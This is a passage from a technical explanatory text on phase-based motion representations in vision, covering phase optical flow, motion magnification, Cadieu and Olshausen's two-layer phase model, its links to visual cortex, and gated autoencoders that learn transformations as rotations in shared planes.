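Gautama and Van Hulle simplify the procedure by using purely spatial filters. They apply 11 Gabor pairs to each frame separately, unwrap each phase over time and fit a straight line to it, whose slope gives $\phi_t$. They reject a component if its phase departs too far from the line, which removes many of the points near singularities and most unwrapping errors.

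Each remaining component restricts the full velocity to a line. Suppose a pattern moves at (1.5, 0.5) pixels per frame. A filter with vertical stripes measures a horizontal component of 1.5, so its line is $v_x=1.5$. A filter whose gradient points along the diagonal measures (1.5 + 0.5)/√2 ≈ 1.41, which gives the line $v_x+v_y=2$. The two lines cross at the pattern's velocity, (1.5, 0.5).

With 11 noisy components, the lines don't meet at one point. Gautama and Van Hulle therefore look for the velocity with the smallest total distance to all the lines, using a small recurrent neural network that converges to it. In a demonstration with 16 points on a circle moving at this same velocity, the network reached it after 98 iterations. Summing distances, rather than squared distances as in least squares, gives a single bad component less influence.

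Phase wrapping limits the speeds the method can measure. On moving noise patterns, accuracy broke down above 3.5 pixels per frame. For the filters with a wavelength of 7.92 pixels, that speed is a phase change of 159 degrees per frame, slightly below the theoretical limit of 180.

The method also assumes that the spatial phase gradient equals the filter's tuned frequency instead of measuring it, which is strictly correct only for filters with an extremely narrow band. At a straight edge, this assumption can hide the aperture problem. For example, two filters tilted 20 degrees from a vertical edge, one to each side, both respond to the edge. Their true phase gradients are both horizontal, so together they constrain only $v_x$. But when the method uses their tuned frequencies, their constraint lines have different slopes and cross near $v_y=0$. The method then returns the horizontal component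 of the edge's velocity as if it were the full velocity, even when the edge is also moving vertically.

### Changing the phase to change the film

If movement changes the phase, it should be possible to create movement by editing the phase. Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues use this in *Phase-Based Video Motion Processing* (2013) to make tiny movements visible. They filter each frame with a complex steerable pyramid, a fixed set of complex filters at several scales and orientations whose outputs can be used to rebuild the image. They then amplify the changes in phase over time within a chosen range of temporal frequencies, and rebuild the film.

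For example, a movement of 0.05 pixels changes the phase of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels by 0.039 radians. Adding 20 times this change to the phase makes the stripes move 1.05 pixels instead, without the program having to calculate a velocity.

An earlier method amplified changes in brightness, which also amplified their noise. Wadhwa and colleagues instead amplify changes in phase, which shifts the noise without strengthening it because each coefficient's magnitude stays the same. They report that their method allows larger amplification and is much less sensitive to noise. The filters' fixed envelopes still limit the amplification, since a movement that is large compared with the envelope no longer looks like a shifted object.

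Frame interpolation, which creates a picture between two existing ones, can use phase in a similar way. Meyer and colleagues published such a method in 2015. The basic step is to give each filter a phase partway between its phases in the two frames. If stripes that repeat every 8 pixels move 2 pixels to the right, half of the phase change moves them 1 pixel. If they move 5 pixels to the right, the phase change wraps and looks like a movement of 3 pixels to the left, so half of it puts the stripes 1.5 pixels to the left instead of 2.5 pixels to the right. Coarse patterns in the same region would still be in the right place, so fine detail would separate from its object unless the method used the coarse phases to correct the fine ones. Continuing the phase change past the second frame would predict a new frame.

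### Phase as input to neural networks

*Making a Case for Learning Motion Representations with Phase* (Pintea and van Gemert, 2016) proposed giving deep networks phase instead of optical flow. It distinguishes Lagrangian from Eulerian descriptions of motion. A Lagrangian description, such as optical flow, follows individual points from frame to frame and can lose them when they leave the picture or pass behind something. An Eulerian description records changes at fixed positions, so the number of measurements stays the same.

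The paper's design splits each frame into phases with a complex steerable pyramid and adds them to the colour image. Orientations become input channels, and each scale gets its own branch of the network. The paper outlines how to use this design to recognise actions, predict motion from a single picture, and transfer motion from a film to a picture or another film, but doesn't test any of these uses with a trained network. Its only demonstration transferred motion to a still image without any learning, and poor alignment caused visible errors.

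Such a network could have trouble with phase because the angle jumps at the end of each turn, although supplying its cosine and sine would avoid this. Pintea and van Gemert also discard the amplitude because it doesn't represent motion, but without it the network can't easily tell a reliable phase from one computed on noise. Phase avoids the search for matching points only while movements are small. Beyond half a wavelength, choosing the right number of turns again requires working out which stripes match.

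### The link to motion energy

The motion-energy model of Adelson and Bergen, which adds the squared outputs of two filters in quadrature, relies on the same geometry as the phase methods. When a pattern moves at velocity $v$, each of its component waves has temporal frequency $\omega=-vk$, where $k$ is the wave's spatial frequency. In a plot of $\omega$ against $k$, all the pattern's power lies on a line through the origin whose slope gives the velocity. In two spatial dimensions, the line becomes a plane. Energy methods infer the slope from the power at several fixed places in the plot, while phase methods compute it from the ratio of the local frequencies, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_x$.

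The two can be connected exactly in one standard case. Let $u$ and $v$ now be the real and imaginary parts of the filter's output, and let $\dot u$ and $\dot v$ be their rates of change. Filters that respond to opposite directions of movement have energies

$$E_1=(u+\dot v)^2+(v-\dot u)^2,\qquad E_2=(u-\dot v)^2+(v+\dot u)^2$$

Expanding the squares and subtracting gives

$$E_1-E_2=4(u\dot v-v\dot u)=4\rho^2\phi_t$$

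The difference between the two energies, called the opponent energy, is four times the squared amplitude multiplied by the rate of phase change. Its sign gives the direction of movement, but its magnitude depends on both speed and contrast. With $\phi_t=-0.39$, the opponent energy is about −6.3 at amplitude 2 and −1.6 at amplitude 1. Dividing by the squared amplitude removes the effect of contrast, and then dividing by the phase gradient gives a velocity.

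The identity requires the second temporal filter to compute the derivative of the first one's output. For other filters, it holds only approximately and within a limited range of frequencies. Barron and colleagues also cite proofs that some energy methods are equivalent to matching by correlation or to Lucas-Kanade, so these families of methods overlap.

Phase and energy methods can still perform quite differently in practice. The comparison included Heeger's energy method, which fits a plane to the outputs of 12 filters at each scale and assumes that the image has equal power at all frequencies. Its error on both tree films was about 4.5 degrees, well above the phase method's. The equal-power assumption and the details of the fit may explain this difference as much as the use of energy does.

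### Fixed filters and learned elements

A learned complex element can also supply a velocity. Its coefficient has only one phase per frame, so the slope of the element's phase map has to replace $\phi_x$, which can't be measured. If the phase map rises by 0.785 radians per pixel and the coefficient's phase advances by 0.39 radians per frame, the element indicates a speed of 0.5 pixels per frame. The half-wavelength limit and the aperture problem still apply.

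Gautama and Van Hulle take the same shortcut, which makes the shape of the pair more important. With a fixed filter and pure translation, errors in $\phi_t$ and $\phi_x$ cancel in the ratio. With a learned element, they don't. If its imaginary part is only half as strong as its real part, a steadily moving edge produces a phase that advances at between half and twice the correct rate. Phase noise also passes directly into the velocity. The error of 16 degrees per frame in the earlier example would be 0.36 pixels per frame for 8-pixel stripes, unless the phase is averaged over more frames.

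But a learned dictionary may reduce interference. A fixed filter adds up everything within its band, which is how singularities arise. A sparse code fits its elements to the image jointly, so it could represent two overlapping patterns with separate elements, each with its own amplitude and phase. This should work best when the patterns differ clearly in position or orientation. For the waves of 8 and 10 pixels, the elements would overlap so much that noise could easily change how the image is divided between them. Cadieu and Olshausen didn't test their elements on optical-flow benchmarks, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

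Learning a dictionary also removes the need to know the transformation in advance. The phase-gradient equation assumes that the pattern shifts, and the Fleet-Jepson method uses filters whose frequencies and directions are chosen to measure that shift. But the phase of a learned pair can follow other changes too, such as rotation. In data without a spatial axis, however, a phase advance can't be converted into a velocity.

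## Learning patterns of phase change across elements

When an object moves across a patch, every complex element that represents part of it changes phase. In each frame, the phase advances by 360 degrees times the distance moved, divided by the element's wavelength along the direction of motion. If the object moves 1 pixel per frame, elements with wavelengths of 8 and 4 pixels along that direction advance by 45 and 90 degrees per frame. The table shows the advances for an object moving to the right, the direction in which phase rises.

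| Element | 1 pixel per frame | 2 pixels per frame | 3 pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes, wavelength 8 pixels | 45° | 90° | 135° |
| Vertical stripes, wavelength 4 pixels | 90° | 180° | 270°, which looks like −90° |
| Stripes tilted 60° from vertical, wavelength 8 pixels | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
| Horizontal stripes, wavelength 8 pixels | 0° | 0° | 0° |

The horizontal and vertical velocities of a rigid movement determine the phase advances of all the elements. Doubling the speed doubles every advance, and the advances for a diagonal movement are the sum of those for its horizontal and vertical parts. Changes in the weights $u=a\cos\phi$ and $v=a\sin\phi$ don't scale and add in this way, because they also depend on the starting phase. At amplitude 4, an advance of 45 degrees changes $u$ by −1.17 if the phase starts at 0 degrees, but by −2.83 if it starts at 45 degrees.

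Cadieu and Olshausen used the phases as input to a second, linear layer. Training leaves each element's zero of phase arbitrary, but subtracting an element's phase in one frame from its phase in the next cancels this offset.

### The second layer

The second layer describes the phase advance of element $i$, written $\dot\phi_i(t)=\phi_i(t)-\phi_i(t-1)$, as

$$\dot\phi_i(t)=\sum_k D_{ik}\,w_k(t)+\nu_i(t)$$

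- $D_{ik}$ is a fixed weight. The weights for one value of $k$ form a phase-shift component, which lists how far each first-layer element turns when that component is active.
- $w_k(t)$ is the component's coefficient in frame $t$. It can be negative, which reverses the movement.
- $\nu_i(t)$ is noise in the phase advance.

The noise has a von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of a Gaussian, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos\nu}$. A larger $\kappa$ means less noise, and $\kappa=10$ gives a typical deviation of about 19 degrees. Since the cosine repeats every full turn, an advance of 359 degrees counts as 2 degrees from an advance of 1 degree. An element whose phase is completely wrong, perhaps because something covered the edge, can add at most $2\kappa$ to the cost.

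The coefficients are sparse, so few components should be active at once. The full cost to minimise is

$$E_2=-\kappa\sum_t\sum_{i:\,a_i(t)>0}\cos\left(\dot\phi_i(t)-[Dw(t)]_i\right)+\beta\sum_{t,k}\log\left(1+\frac{w_k(t)^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where $[Dw(t)]_i$ is the predicted advance, $\beta$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty and $s$ sets its scale. The penalty grows slowly for large coefficients. One component at $10s$ costs $4.6\beta$, whereas two components at $5s$ each cost $6.5\beta$. Doubling the single coefficient to $20s$ raises its cost only to $6.0\beta$. The model therefore prefers to explain a fast movement with one strong component rather than several weaker ones.

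The first sum leaves out elements with zero amplitude because they have no phase. As written, this condition applies only to the current frame, but the phase advance also depends on the previous frame. An element that has just switched on has no meaningful previous phase, so an implementation should include only elements with positive amplitude in both frames.

### Deriving the updates

Differentiating $E_2$ with respect to a coefficient gives the downhill direction

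$$-\frac{\partial E_2}{\partial w_k(t)}=\kappa\sum_{i:\,a_i(t)>0}\sin\left(\dot\phi_i(t)-[Dw(t)]_i\right)D_{ik}-\frac{2\beta\,w_k(t)}{s^2+w_k(t)^2}$$

The first term raises the coefficient when the elements turn further than predicted in the direction of the component's weights. The second pulls the coefficient back towards zero.

Cadieu and Olshausen print the second term with a plus sign, but gradient descent on their cost requires a minus sign. Olshausen and colleagues write the same cost with a negative cosine term and a positive penalty, which confirms the minus sign. Cadieu and Olshausen's amplitude rule also subtracts the derivative of its penalty, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint.

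A program that copied the misprint would exaggerate motion. For example, a component for rightward motion has weights proportional to 1 and 2 on the table's two elements with vertical stripes, or 0.45 and 0.89 after scaling to unit length. At 1 pixel per frame, the elements' phases advance by 0.785 and 1.571 radians, which a coefficient of 1.76 reproduces exactly. With $\kappa=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $s=1$, the coefficient settles at 1.67 (0.95 pixels per frame) under the correct rule and at 1.84 (1.05 pixels per frame) under the printed one.

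The weights follow the rule

$$\Delta D_{ik}\propto\kappa\sum_{t:\,a_i(t)>0}\sin\left(\dot\phi_i(t)-[Dw(t)]_i\right)w_k(t)$$

If an element repeatedly turns further than predicted while $w_k$ is positive, its weight in that component increases. After each update, Cadieu and Olshausen rescale the components to unit length, for the same reason as in the first layer.

### Training in stages

Cadieu and Olshausen used 100 phase-shift components for the 400 complex elements, or 40,000 weights, and started them at random values. Training had three stages:

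1. They trained the first layer alone until it converged.
2. They inferred phases using only the first-layer cost and trained the phase-shift components on the resulting advances.
3. Once the second layer began to converge, they inferred amplitudes, phases and second-layer coefficients together by minimising the sum of both costs, and continued training both layers.

The separate start saved time, and joint inference improved convergence in the second layer. The first-layer elements changed little after their initial training.

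Joint inference also handles weak elements better. The cosine term gives an element at amplitude 0.1 the same weight as one at amplitude 4, although the weaker element's phase is much noisier. In the second stage, the phases are fixed, so this noise goes directly into the second layer. In the third stage, inference can adjust the phases of weak elements to fit the prediction, and these elements have less influence on the result.

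### What the components represent

If a component represents a known movement, its weight for each element should follow the formula $k_xv_x+k_yv_y$. This is the rate at which the phase advances for an element centred at $(x,y)$ with spatial frequencies $k_x$ and $k_y$, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ give the velocity at that point. The table lists the weights that several movements would produce, with position measured from the centre of the movement.

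| Movement | Weight, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Translation to the right | $k_x$, at every position |
| Local translation to the right | $k_x$ within one region, zero elsewhere |
| Horizontal expansion | $k_x x$ |
| Rotation | $k_y x-k_x y$ |

Cadieu and Olshausen looked for such patterns in the position and frequency plots described earlier, colouring the point for each first-layer element by its weight in the component. They showed 16 of the 100 components, chosen at random. Some affected the whole patch and others only part of it. In several frequency plots, the weights rose steadily from one side to the other, which indicated rigid translation.

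Frequency plots are less helpful for expansion. Two elements with the same frequency on opposite sides of the centre have opposite weights, so their colours would mix in the plot instead of forming a ramp. Animations show such movements more clearly. Cadieu and Olshausen activated four representative components, one at a time, on four still patches, first with a positive coefficient and then with a negative one:

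- The first moved the whole patch along a 45-degree diagonal.
- The second moved only the lower part vertically. In a patch with two strong edges, the lower edge moved and the upper one stayed in place.
- The third moved the left and right halves horizontally in opposite directions, so stripes came closer together or spread apart.
- The fourth warped the upper part in a way that looked like a local rotation but had no simple description.

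Each component produced a similar movement in all four patches, whether they contained a single edge or more complicated structure. Cadieu and Olshausen call this a transformational invariant, meaning a way of moving that different shapes can share. They believed that some components came from temporal aliasing in the films, and they couldn't explain others.

This evidence is mainly visual. Cadieu and Olshausen did not report how many components were of each type, and wrote that they were looking for ways to quantify the types. One could fit each component's 400 weights with a velocity that varies linearly across the patch, which takes six numbers. A good fit would identify translation, expansion, rotation or a combination, and the remaining error would show how much of the component the fit misses. Local movements would need an additional variable for the region.

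The animations also test only how a coefficient changes an image, not whether inference assigns the same coefficient to different shapes moving at the same velocity. Because of the aperture problem, horizontal and diagonal movement may fit a patch equally well if it contains only a vertical edge. The sparsity penalty then determines which one is inferred. To test whether inference is invariant to shape, one could move many photographs at known velocities and compare the inferred coefficients.

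Adding components works well for movements in different parts of the patch, but not for two overlapping transparent patterns. If one component moves everything to the right and another moves everything upwards, activating both moves every element diagonally. Representing separate movements in the same place would require components that each affect only one pattern's elements.

A second layer is useful only when many phases change together. If weekdays and months in a language model each had one complex element, they would provide only two phases, so a second layer would have very little shared structure to learn.

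### Feedback from the second layer to phase

In joint inference, the second layer also influences the phases from which it learns. The downhill direction for a phase becomes

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}a_i(t)\sum_x r\,Q_i-\kappa\sin\left(\dot\phi_i(t)-[Dw(t)]_i\right)+\kappa\sin\left(\dot\phi_i(t+1)-[Dw(t+1)]_i\right)$$

where $r$ is the residual and $Q_i$ is the element's pattern a quarter turn ahead, as before. The first term fits the phase to the image. The other two pull it towards values that make the advances from the previous frame and to the next frame agree with the second layer. When all second-layer coefficients are zero, this favours phases that don't change.

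Only the term for the image contains the amplitude, so the second layer affects weak elements most. Suppose $\kappa=10$ and the phases in the neighbouring frames match the second layer's predictions. The phase errors calculated earlier then fall from 11 to about 8 degrees for a strong element, and from 34 to about 3 degrees for a weak one.

This explains why phases that were erratic with the first layer alone became much more regular in the full model. However, a regular phase may still be wrong, because weak elements will smoothly follow the movement the second layer predicts even when that prediction is wrong.

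Cadieu and Olshausen suggest that feedback could also resolve the aperture problem and temporal aliasing. The table at the start of this section includes an example of aliasing. At 3 pixels per frame to the right, the elements with wavelengths of 8 and 4 pixels appear to advance by 135 and −90 degrees. Judged from the finer element alone, the movement would seem to be 1 pixel to the left. But that movement would advance the coarser element by −45 degrees, which is half a turn from the measured 135 degrees. A movement of 3 pixels to the right fits both elements exactly, so its cost is lower by $2\kappa$, apart from the sparsity penalty.

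Gradient descent may still miss this solution. If the coefficient starts at zero, the finer element influences it more because its weight is twice as large. The coefficient then becomes negative and settles near the wrong answer of 1 pixel to the left. Starting from the coefficient inferred for the previous frame would help if the movement were steady. Cadieu and Olshausen don't report how often feedback corrects such errors.

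### Adding units for form

The second layer of the 2009 model represents only phase, even though amplitudes also form patterns. For example, if a long vertical edge covers three vertically stacked elements, all three have high amplitudes for as long as the edge stays in their windows. Cadieu and Olshausen noted that Karklin and Lewicki had already learned such patterns from still images, and planned to combine the two approaches.

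*Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies* (2012) describes a model that learns patterns of phase change across elements. Cadieu (2012) presented the result in a talk with the same title. The model's second layer has two populations of units. Form units receive the amplitudes, which persist over time, and learn extended contours, edges at several scales, textures and boundaries between textures. Motion units receive the changing phases and learn translations in different directions and over areas of different sizes, as well as more complex deformations.

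For the vertical edge, one form unit could have positive weights on the amplitudes of the three elements, while a motion unit describes the phase advance they share. If the edge stops, the motion coefficient falls to zero and the form coefficient stays the same. If a texture moving at the same velocity replaces the edge, the form coefficients change instead.

According to Cadieu's guide to the released code, the program learns the phase-shift components first and the amplitude components afterwards, and stores them in separate matrices. The guide's steps don't include a final stage that trains everything together. With a graphics processor, the code can handle patches of 32 by 32 pixels in a reasonable time.

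Neither population describes how the phases fit together within one frame. If every phase in a patch started at a random value and then advanced correctly, the second layer would detect the same movement, but the image would lose its edges. Cadieu's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Models of Phase Variables for Visual Representation and Neural Dynamics*, examined this problem in still images. Relationships between pairs of phases could not account for long-range alignments along edges, so he developed a model with additional hidden variables, which could generate long, continuous edges.

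The model in *Predictive and Invariant Representations via Motion and Form Factorization in Natural Scenes* (Yun, 2025) also separates form from motion. Yun reports that training it on natural videos produced responses like those of complex cells, and units for transformations that were not specific to one object. The model multiplies its form and motion variables instead of adding phase advances. Its results support the general idea of separate variables, but don't test Cadieu and Olshausen's linear layer.

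### Predictions for the visual cortex

Cadieu and Olshausen presented both layers as predictions about the brain. Their first layer corresponds to the primary visual cortex, V1, and their second to the middle temporal area, MT, where many neurons respond to the direction of movement. They wrote that nobody knew whether or how V1 represents phase, and suggested looking for neurons that behave like the model's phase variables. In the model, feedback from higher areas would also make V1's representation of phase more consistent with the movement of the whole scene.

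In MT, they pointed to a similarity with pattern cells, neurons that signal the direction in which a whole pattern moves, whatever the orientation of its contours. Other MT neurons, called component cells, respond to the movement of the separate contours. *Texture‐dependent motion signals in primate middle temporal area* describes recordings from anaesthetised marmosets viewing synthetic textures and natural images. The direction tuning of pattern cells was broad and remained largely stable across textures. This agrees with the prediction that some units respond to movement independently of form, but it doesn't show that MT computes movement from phase advances.

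Other models can produce the same kind of selectivity. In *Pattern Motion Processing by MT Neurons*, Zarei Eskikand, Kameneva and colleagues (2019) simulated three types of V1 neuron that provide input to MT. The relative strengths of these inputs could determine whether an MT neuron behaved as a pattern cell or a component cell, without the usual hierarchy in which pattern cells add up the outputs of component cells. Singer and Taylor (2023) offer another account, based on predicting future input, and argue that no single principle had yet explained the variety of motion tuning along the visual pathway.

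The model's coefficients also differ from neural responses in two ways. Because firing rates can't be negative, the brain would need at least two neurons to represent a coefficient that can take either sign. The coefficient of a single translation component grows with speed, whereas many MT neurons respond most strongly at a preferred speed. To compare the model with neural recordings, one would have to specify how coefficients become firing rates.

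Chuang and Olshausen (2025) and Chuang and colleagues (2025) develop the theory further in their work on V1, but they report simulations rather than recordings. Chuang and colleagues interpret the dependencies between phases as a signal that later stages of processing could use. To test the theory directly, researchers would first need to find V1 neurons whose activity tracks phase separately from amplitude. They could then reduce feedback from MT and measure whether those phase signals become less regular, as the model predicts.

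## Learning phase shifts with gated autoencoders

Cadieu and Olshausen's model finds a phase for every element in every frame and then represents the phase advances as a sum of components. A gated autoencoder computes phase differences more directly. It multiplies filter responses to one image by filter responses to another, and certain sums of these products depend on the phase difference between the two responses but not on the absolute phase of either. It learns its filters from pairs of images, such as successive frames of a movie.

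### Why the network multiplies

A mapping unit is a hidden unit that encodes the transformation between two inputs. Memisevic (2011) recounts in *Learning to relate images* that Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in 1981. The main change since then is that networks learn the connections from large data sets.

Adding filter responses isn't enough to detect a transformation. Suppose a unit should detect an edge moving one pixel to the right. It adds one filter's response to the first image and the response of a copy of that filter, shifted one pixel to the right, to the second image. An edge that moves this way might give responses of 1 and 1, while a stronger edge that appears in the first image and then vanishes might give 2 and 0. The sum is 2 in both cases, but the product is 1 for the moving edge and 0 for the vanishing edge.

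The same idea works with single pixels. For a row of five pixels $x_1,\dots,x_5$ and a second row $y_1,\dots,y_5$, a mapping unit for a one-pixel shift to the right computes $x_1y_2+x_2y_3+x_3y_4+x_4y_5$. If the first row is 01010 and the second is 00101, the sum is 2. If the second row is an unshifted copy of the first, the sum is 0.

### The factored gated autoencoder

In 2007, Memisevic and Hinton built a learned version of this scheme, the gated Boltzmann machine, in which each pixel of the first image scales the connections between the pixels of the second image and the hidden units. The model needs one weight for every combination of first pixel, second pixel and hidden unit, which is about 7.3 million weights for 13 by 13 pixel patches and 256 hidden units. *Learning to Represent Spatial Transformations with Factored Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* (2010) replaced the full set of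 weights with a low-rank approximation. The factored network applies filters to each image and multiplies the responses in matched pairs, called factors. With 256 factors, the same example needs about 152,000 weights.

Memisevic turned the factored model into an autoencoder in 2011. If $x$ and $y$ now stand for the two images, written as lists of pixel values, the encoder computes the mapping units as

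$$m=s\big(W(Ux\odot Vy)\big)$$

The rows of $U$ are the filters for the first image and the rows of $V$ are the filters for the second. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists of responses entry by entry, $W$ sets how much each product contributes to each mapping unit, and $s$ is a function that squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. The decoder rebuilds either image from the other one and the mapping units:

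$$\tilde y=V^{\mathsf T}\big(Ux\odot W^{\mathsf T}m\big),\qquad \tilde x=U^{\mathsf T}\big(Vy\odot W^{\mathsf T}m\big)$$

Here $^{\mathsf T}$ denotes the transpose, so the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Training minimises

$$L=\|x-\tilde x\|^2+\|y-\tilde y\|^2$$

by gradient descent. No step searches for the best coefficients, as inference in a sparse code does, because the encoder computes $m$ in one pass.

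The decoder can also apply an inferred transformation to a new image. Memisevic shows a gated Boltzmann machine that infers a shift from one pair of random-dot images and then shifts a different image by the same amount. This is a stricter test than reconstruction, because mapping units that had stored the content of the first pair would produce the wrong image.

### Transformations as rotations of shared planes

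*On multi-view feature learning* (Memisevic, 2012) explains what such a network learns by considering transformations of the form $y=Lx$, where $L$ is an orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. Any rearrangement of the pixels is orthogonal, including a shift in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other.

An orthogonal matrix $L$ divides the space of images into perpendicular planes and rotates each by its own angle, apart from some single directions that it leaves unchanged or reverses. This follows from its eigenvectors, the vectors that $L$ only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues all have absolute value 1, so each is either ±1 or a complex number $e^{j\alpha}$. The complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and the real and imaginary parts of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $e^{j\alpha}$ span a plane that $L$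 rotates by $\alpha$.

A row of eight pixels with wrap-around has three such planes. Sine and cosine stripes with a wavelength of 8 pixels span the first, those with a wavelength of 4 pixels the second, and those with a wavelength of 2⅔ pixels the third. A one-pixel shift turns these planes by 45, 90 and 135 degrees respectively, and a two-pixel shift turns them by twice as much.

Two transformations share their planes in this way if they commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Suppose $AB=BA$ and $v$ is an eigenvector of $B$, so that $Bv=\lambda v$. Then

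$$B(Av)=A(Bv)=\lambda(Av)$$

so $Av$ is also an eigenvector of $B$ with the same number $\lambda$. If only one direction has that number, $Av$ must be a multiple of $v$, which makes $v$ an eigenvector of $A$ as well. A single set of filters can therefore describe every transformation in a commuting family, and only the angles differ from one transformation to the next.

The condition that only one direction has the number $\lambda$ affects which training data will work. A four-pixel shift turns the first plane in the example by half a turn (180 degrees) and the third by one and a half turns, which has the same effect. Pairs that show only this shift can't separate the stripes of 8 pixels from those of 2⅔ pixels, because any mixture of the two planes would fit equally well. Adding one-pixel shifts to the data removes the ambiguity.

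### Measuring the angle in one plane

Let $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(y_1,y_2)$ be the coordinates of the two images in one plane, with amplitudes $a_x$ and $a_y$ and phases $\phi_x$ and $\phi_y$. Two combinations of products give the angle between them:

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=a_xa_y\cos(\phi_y-\phi_x)$$

$$x_1y_2-x_2y_1=a_xa_y\sin(\phi_y-\phi_x)$$

If the first image is at 20 degrees and the second at 65, both with amplitude 1, the two combinations are the cosine and sine of 45 degrees, which both equal 0.71. The table repeats the calculation for two other pairs 45 degrees apart.

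| Phases of the two images | $x_1y_1$ | $x_2y_2$ | Cosine combination | $x_1y_2$ | $x_2y_1$ | Sine combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° and 65° | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 45° and 90° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 110° and 155° | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −0.14 | −0.85 | 0.71 |

Each product changes with the starting phase, but the combinations don't. Each factor forms only one product, so this arrangement needs four factors per plane.

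Memisevic describes mapping units as detectors with a preferred angle $\theta$. The network turns the first image's filters by $\theta$ before multiplying, and the sum of two products becomes

$$r^\theta=a_xa_y\cos(\phi_y-\phi_x-\theta)$$

This is largest when the second image is $\theta$ ahead of the first. (*Learning to relate images* prints one intermediate step with the opposite sign, which would put the peak at $-\theta$.) The tuning is broad. With unit amplitudes, a detector for 45 degrees outputs 0.87 at both 15 and 75 degrees, so determining the angle takes at least two detectors with different preferred angles. Energy models, which add squares instead of products, behave similarly when their filters cover both images, because the square of a sum of two responses includes their product.

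### Weak responses and pooling

The factor $a_xa_y$ makes the detector's output depend on contrast and content as well as on the angle. Dividing by it would leave a pure cosine, but the division is unstable when an image's projection onto the plane is close to zero. The phase of such a small projection is mostly noise, and after the division its output could be as large as a reliable one. Memisevic calls this the subspace aperture problem, because it extends the aperture problem to transformations other than movement.

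The network can instead leave the products unnormalised and add up detectors from several planes. A mapping unit for a one-pixel shift could combine a detector for 45 degrees in the 8-pixel plane with one for 90 degrees in the 4-pixel plane. Suppose both images have amplitude 4 in the first plane and 0.5 in the second, and noise has added 90 degrees to the phase shift in the second plane. The detectors contribute 16 and 0, out of a possible 16 and 0.25, so the sum reaches 98 per cent of its maximum. If the network had normalised each plane first, the sum would reach half of its maximum.

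Pooling also resolves ambiguous angles. A one-pixel shift turns the 4-pixel plane by 90 degrees and the 8-pixel plane by 45. A five-pixel shift turns the 4-pixel plane by 450 degrees, which looks the same as 90, but it turns the 8-pixel plane by 225. With equal amplitudes, the two detectors' responses add for the one-pixel shift and cancel for the five-pixel shift.

The sum still depends partly on image content, because an image with little structure in any of the pooled planes gives a small sum for every transformation. The analysis therefore assumes that the images have equal contrast and that the filters for the second image are rotated versions of those for the first, with the same length. In practice, researchers normalise the contrast of the patches and keep the filters at roughly equal length during training, which also stabilises learning.

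### The filters that training produces

Random-dot images are a useful test because they have no structure of their own, so any regularity in the filters must come from the relation between the images. Models trained on shifted dots learn Fourier components, which are stripes across the whole patch. The filter for the second image is displaced in phase from the filter for the first. Models trained on rotated dots learn the circular counterpart, waves that run around the centre. These are the planes that the derivation predicts for shifts and rotations.

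To check for quadrature pairs, Memisevic fixed part of the pooling so that neighbouring filters had to share a sum. The filters in each pair were about a quarter cycle apart. Without that constraint, training determines the planes only up to a linear transformation, so the filters for one plane may be spread over several factors instead of forming a pair. A user who wants complex elements would have to build the pairing into the network or recover it afterwards.

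To model movies, Memisevic joined ten successive frames into one vector and used it as both inputs to the network. On moving dots and on van Hateren's natural films, each filter became a short sequence of patterns whose phase advanced by the same amount from frame to frame. Such a filter can represent only a transformation that stays the same from frame to frame. When the dots rotated for five frames and then moved in a straight line for five, the network learned separate filters for the two motions, and each filter was nearly blank during the five frames of the other motion.

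Natural film is a weaker test of the theory than moving dots, because ordinary sparse coding of still images also produces striped filters. The dot experiments show that a learned filter pair can come from the transformation alone. Lies and colleagues showed the same for slow amplitudes, using shifted noise patches.

### Classifying movements and digits

In *Modeling sequential data using higher-order relational features and predictive training*, Michalski, Memisevic and Konda (2014) measured how well the mapping units identify a known movement. They cut 13 by 13 pixel patches from photographs and moved them by up to 3 pixels in each direction per frame, or rotated them by any angle. A linear classifier then sorted the mapping-unit outputs into eight classes of movement. When the network was trained with the reconstruction loss, the classifier was 97.6 per cent accurate for rotations and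 76.4 per cent accurate for shifts, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

Each shift class covered a quadrant of directions and either slow or fast movement, so these figures don't measure how precisely the network estimates speed. Shifts have two parameters and rotations only one, which may account for part of the gap.

The same planes also yield features that stay constant under a transformation. Rotating an image changes the phase in each plane but not the amplitude, so squared amplitudes should identify an object at any orientation. Memisevic trained a gated autoencoder with 2,000 factors only on rotating dots, then applied it to handwritten digits at random angles. At every training set size, a linear classifier on the amplitudes did about as well as, or better than, nearest-neighbour matching of the raw images. With half of the 12,000 training digits, the classifier did roughly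 as well as nearest-neighbour matching did with all of them.

### A probability for every angle

A mapping unit's output is larger when the evidence is stronger, but it isn't a probability. *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) uses the same planes in a Bayesian model called Toroidal Subgroup Analysis. The model assumes that the second image equals the first with its component in each plane rotated by an unknown angle, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prior on each angle is a von Mises distribution, like the one for phase noise in Cadieu and Olshausen's second layer.

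A von Mises distribution can be written as an arrow whose direction is the most probable angle and whose length is the precision. The images update the prior arrow $\eta$ to

$$\hat\eta=\eta+\frac{a_xa_y}{\sigma^2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the measured angle $\phi_y-\phi_x$. The added arrow consists of the cosine and sine combinations from the table, divided by the noise variance. The result is again a von Mises distribution, so the full calculation takes one pass and no iterative search.

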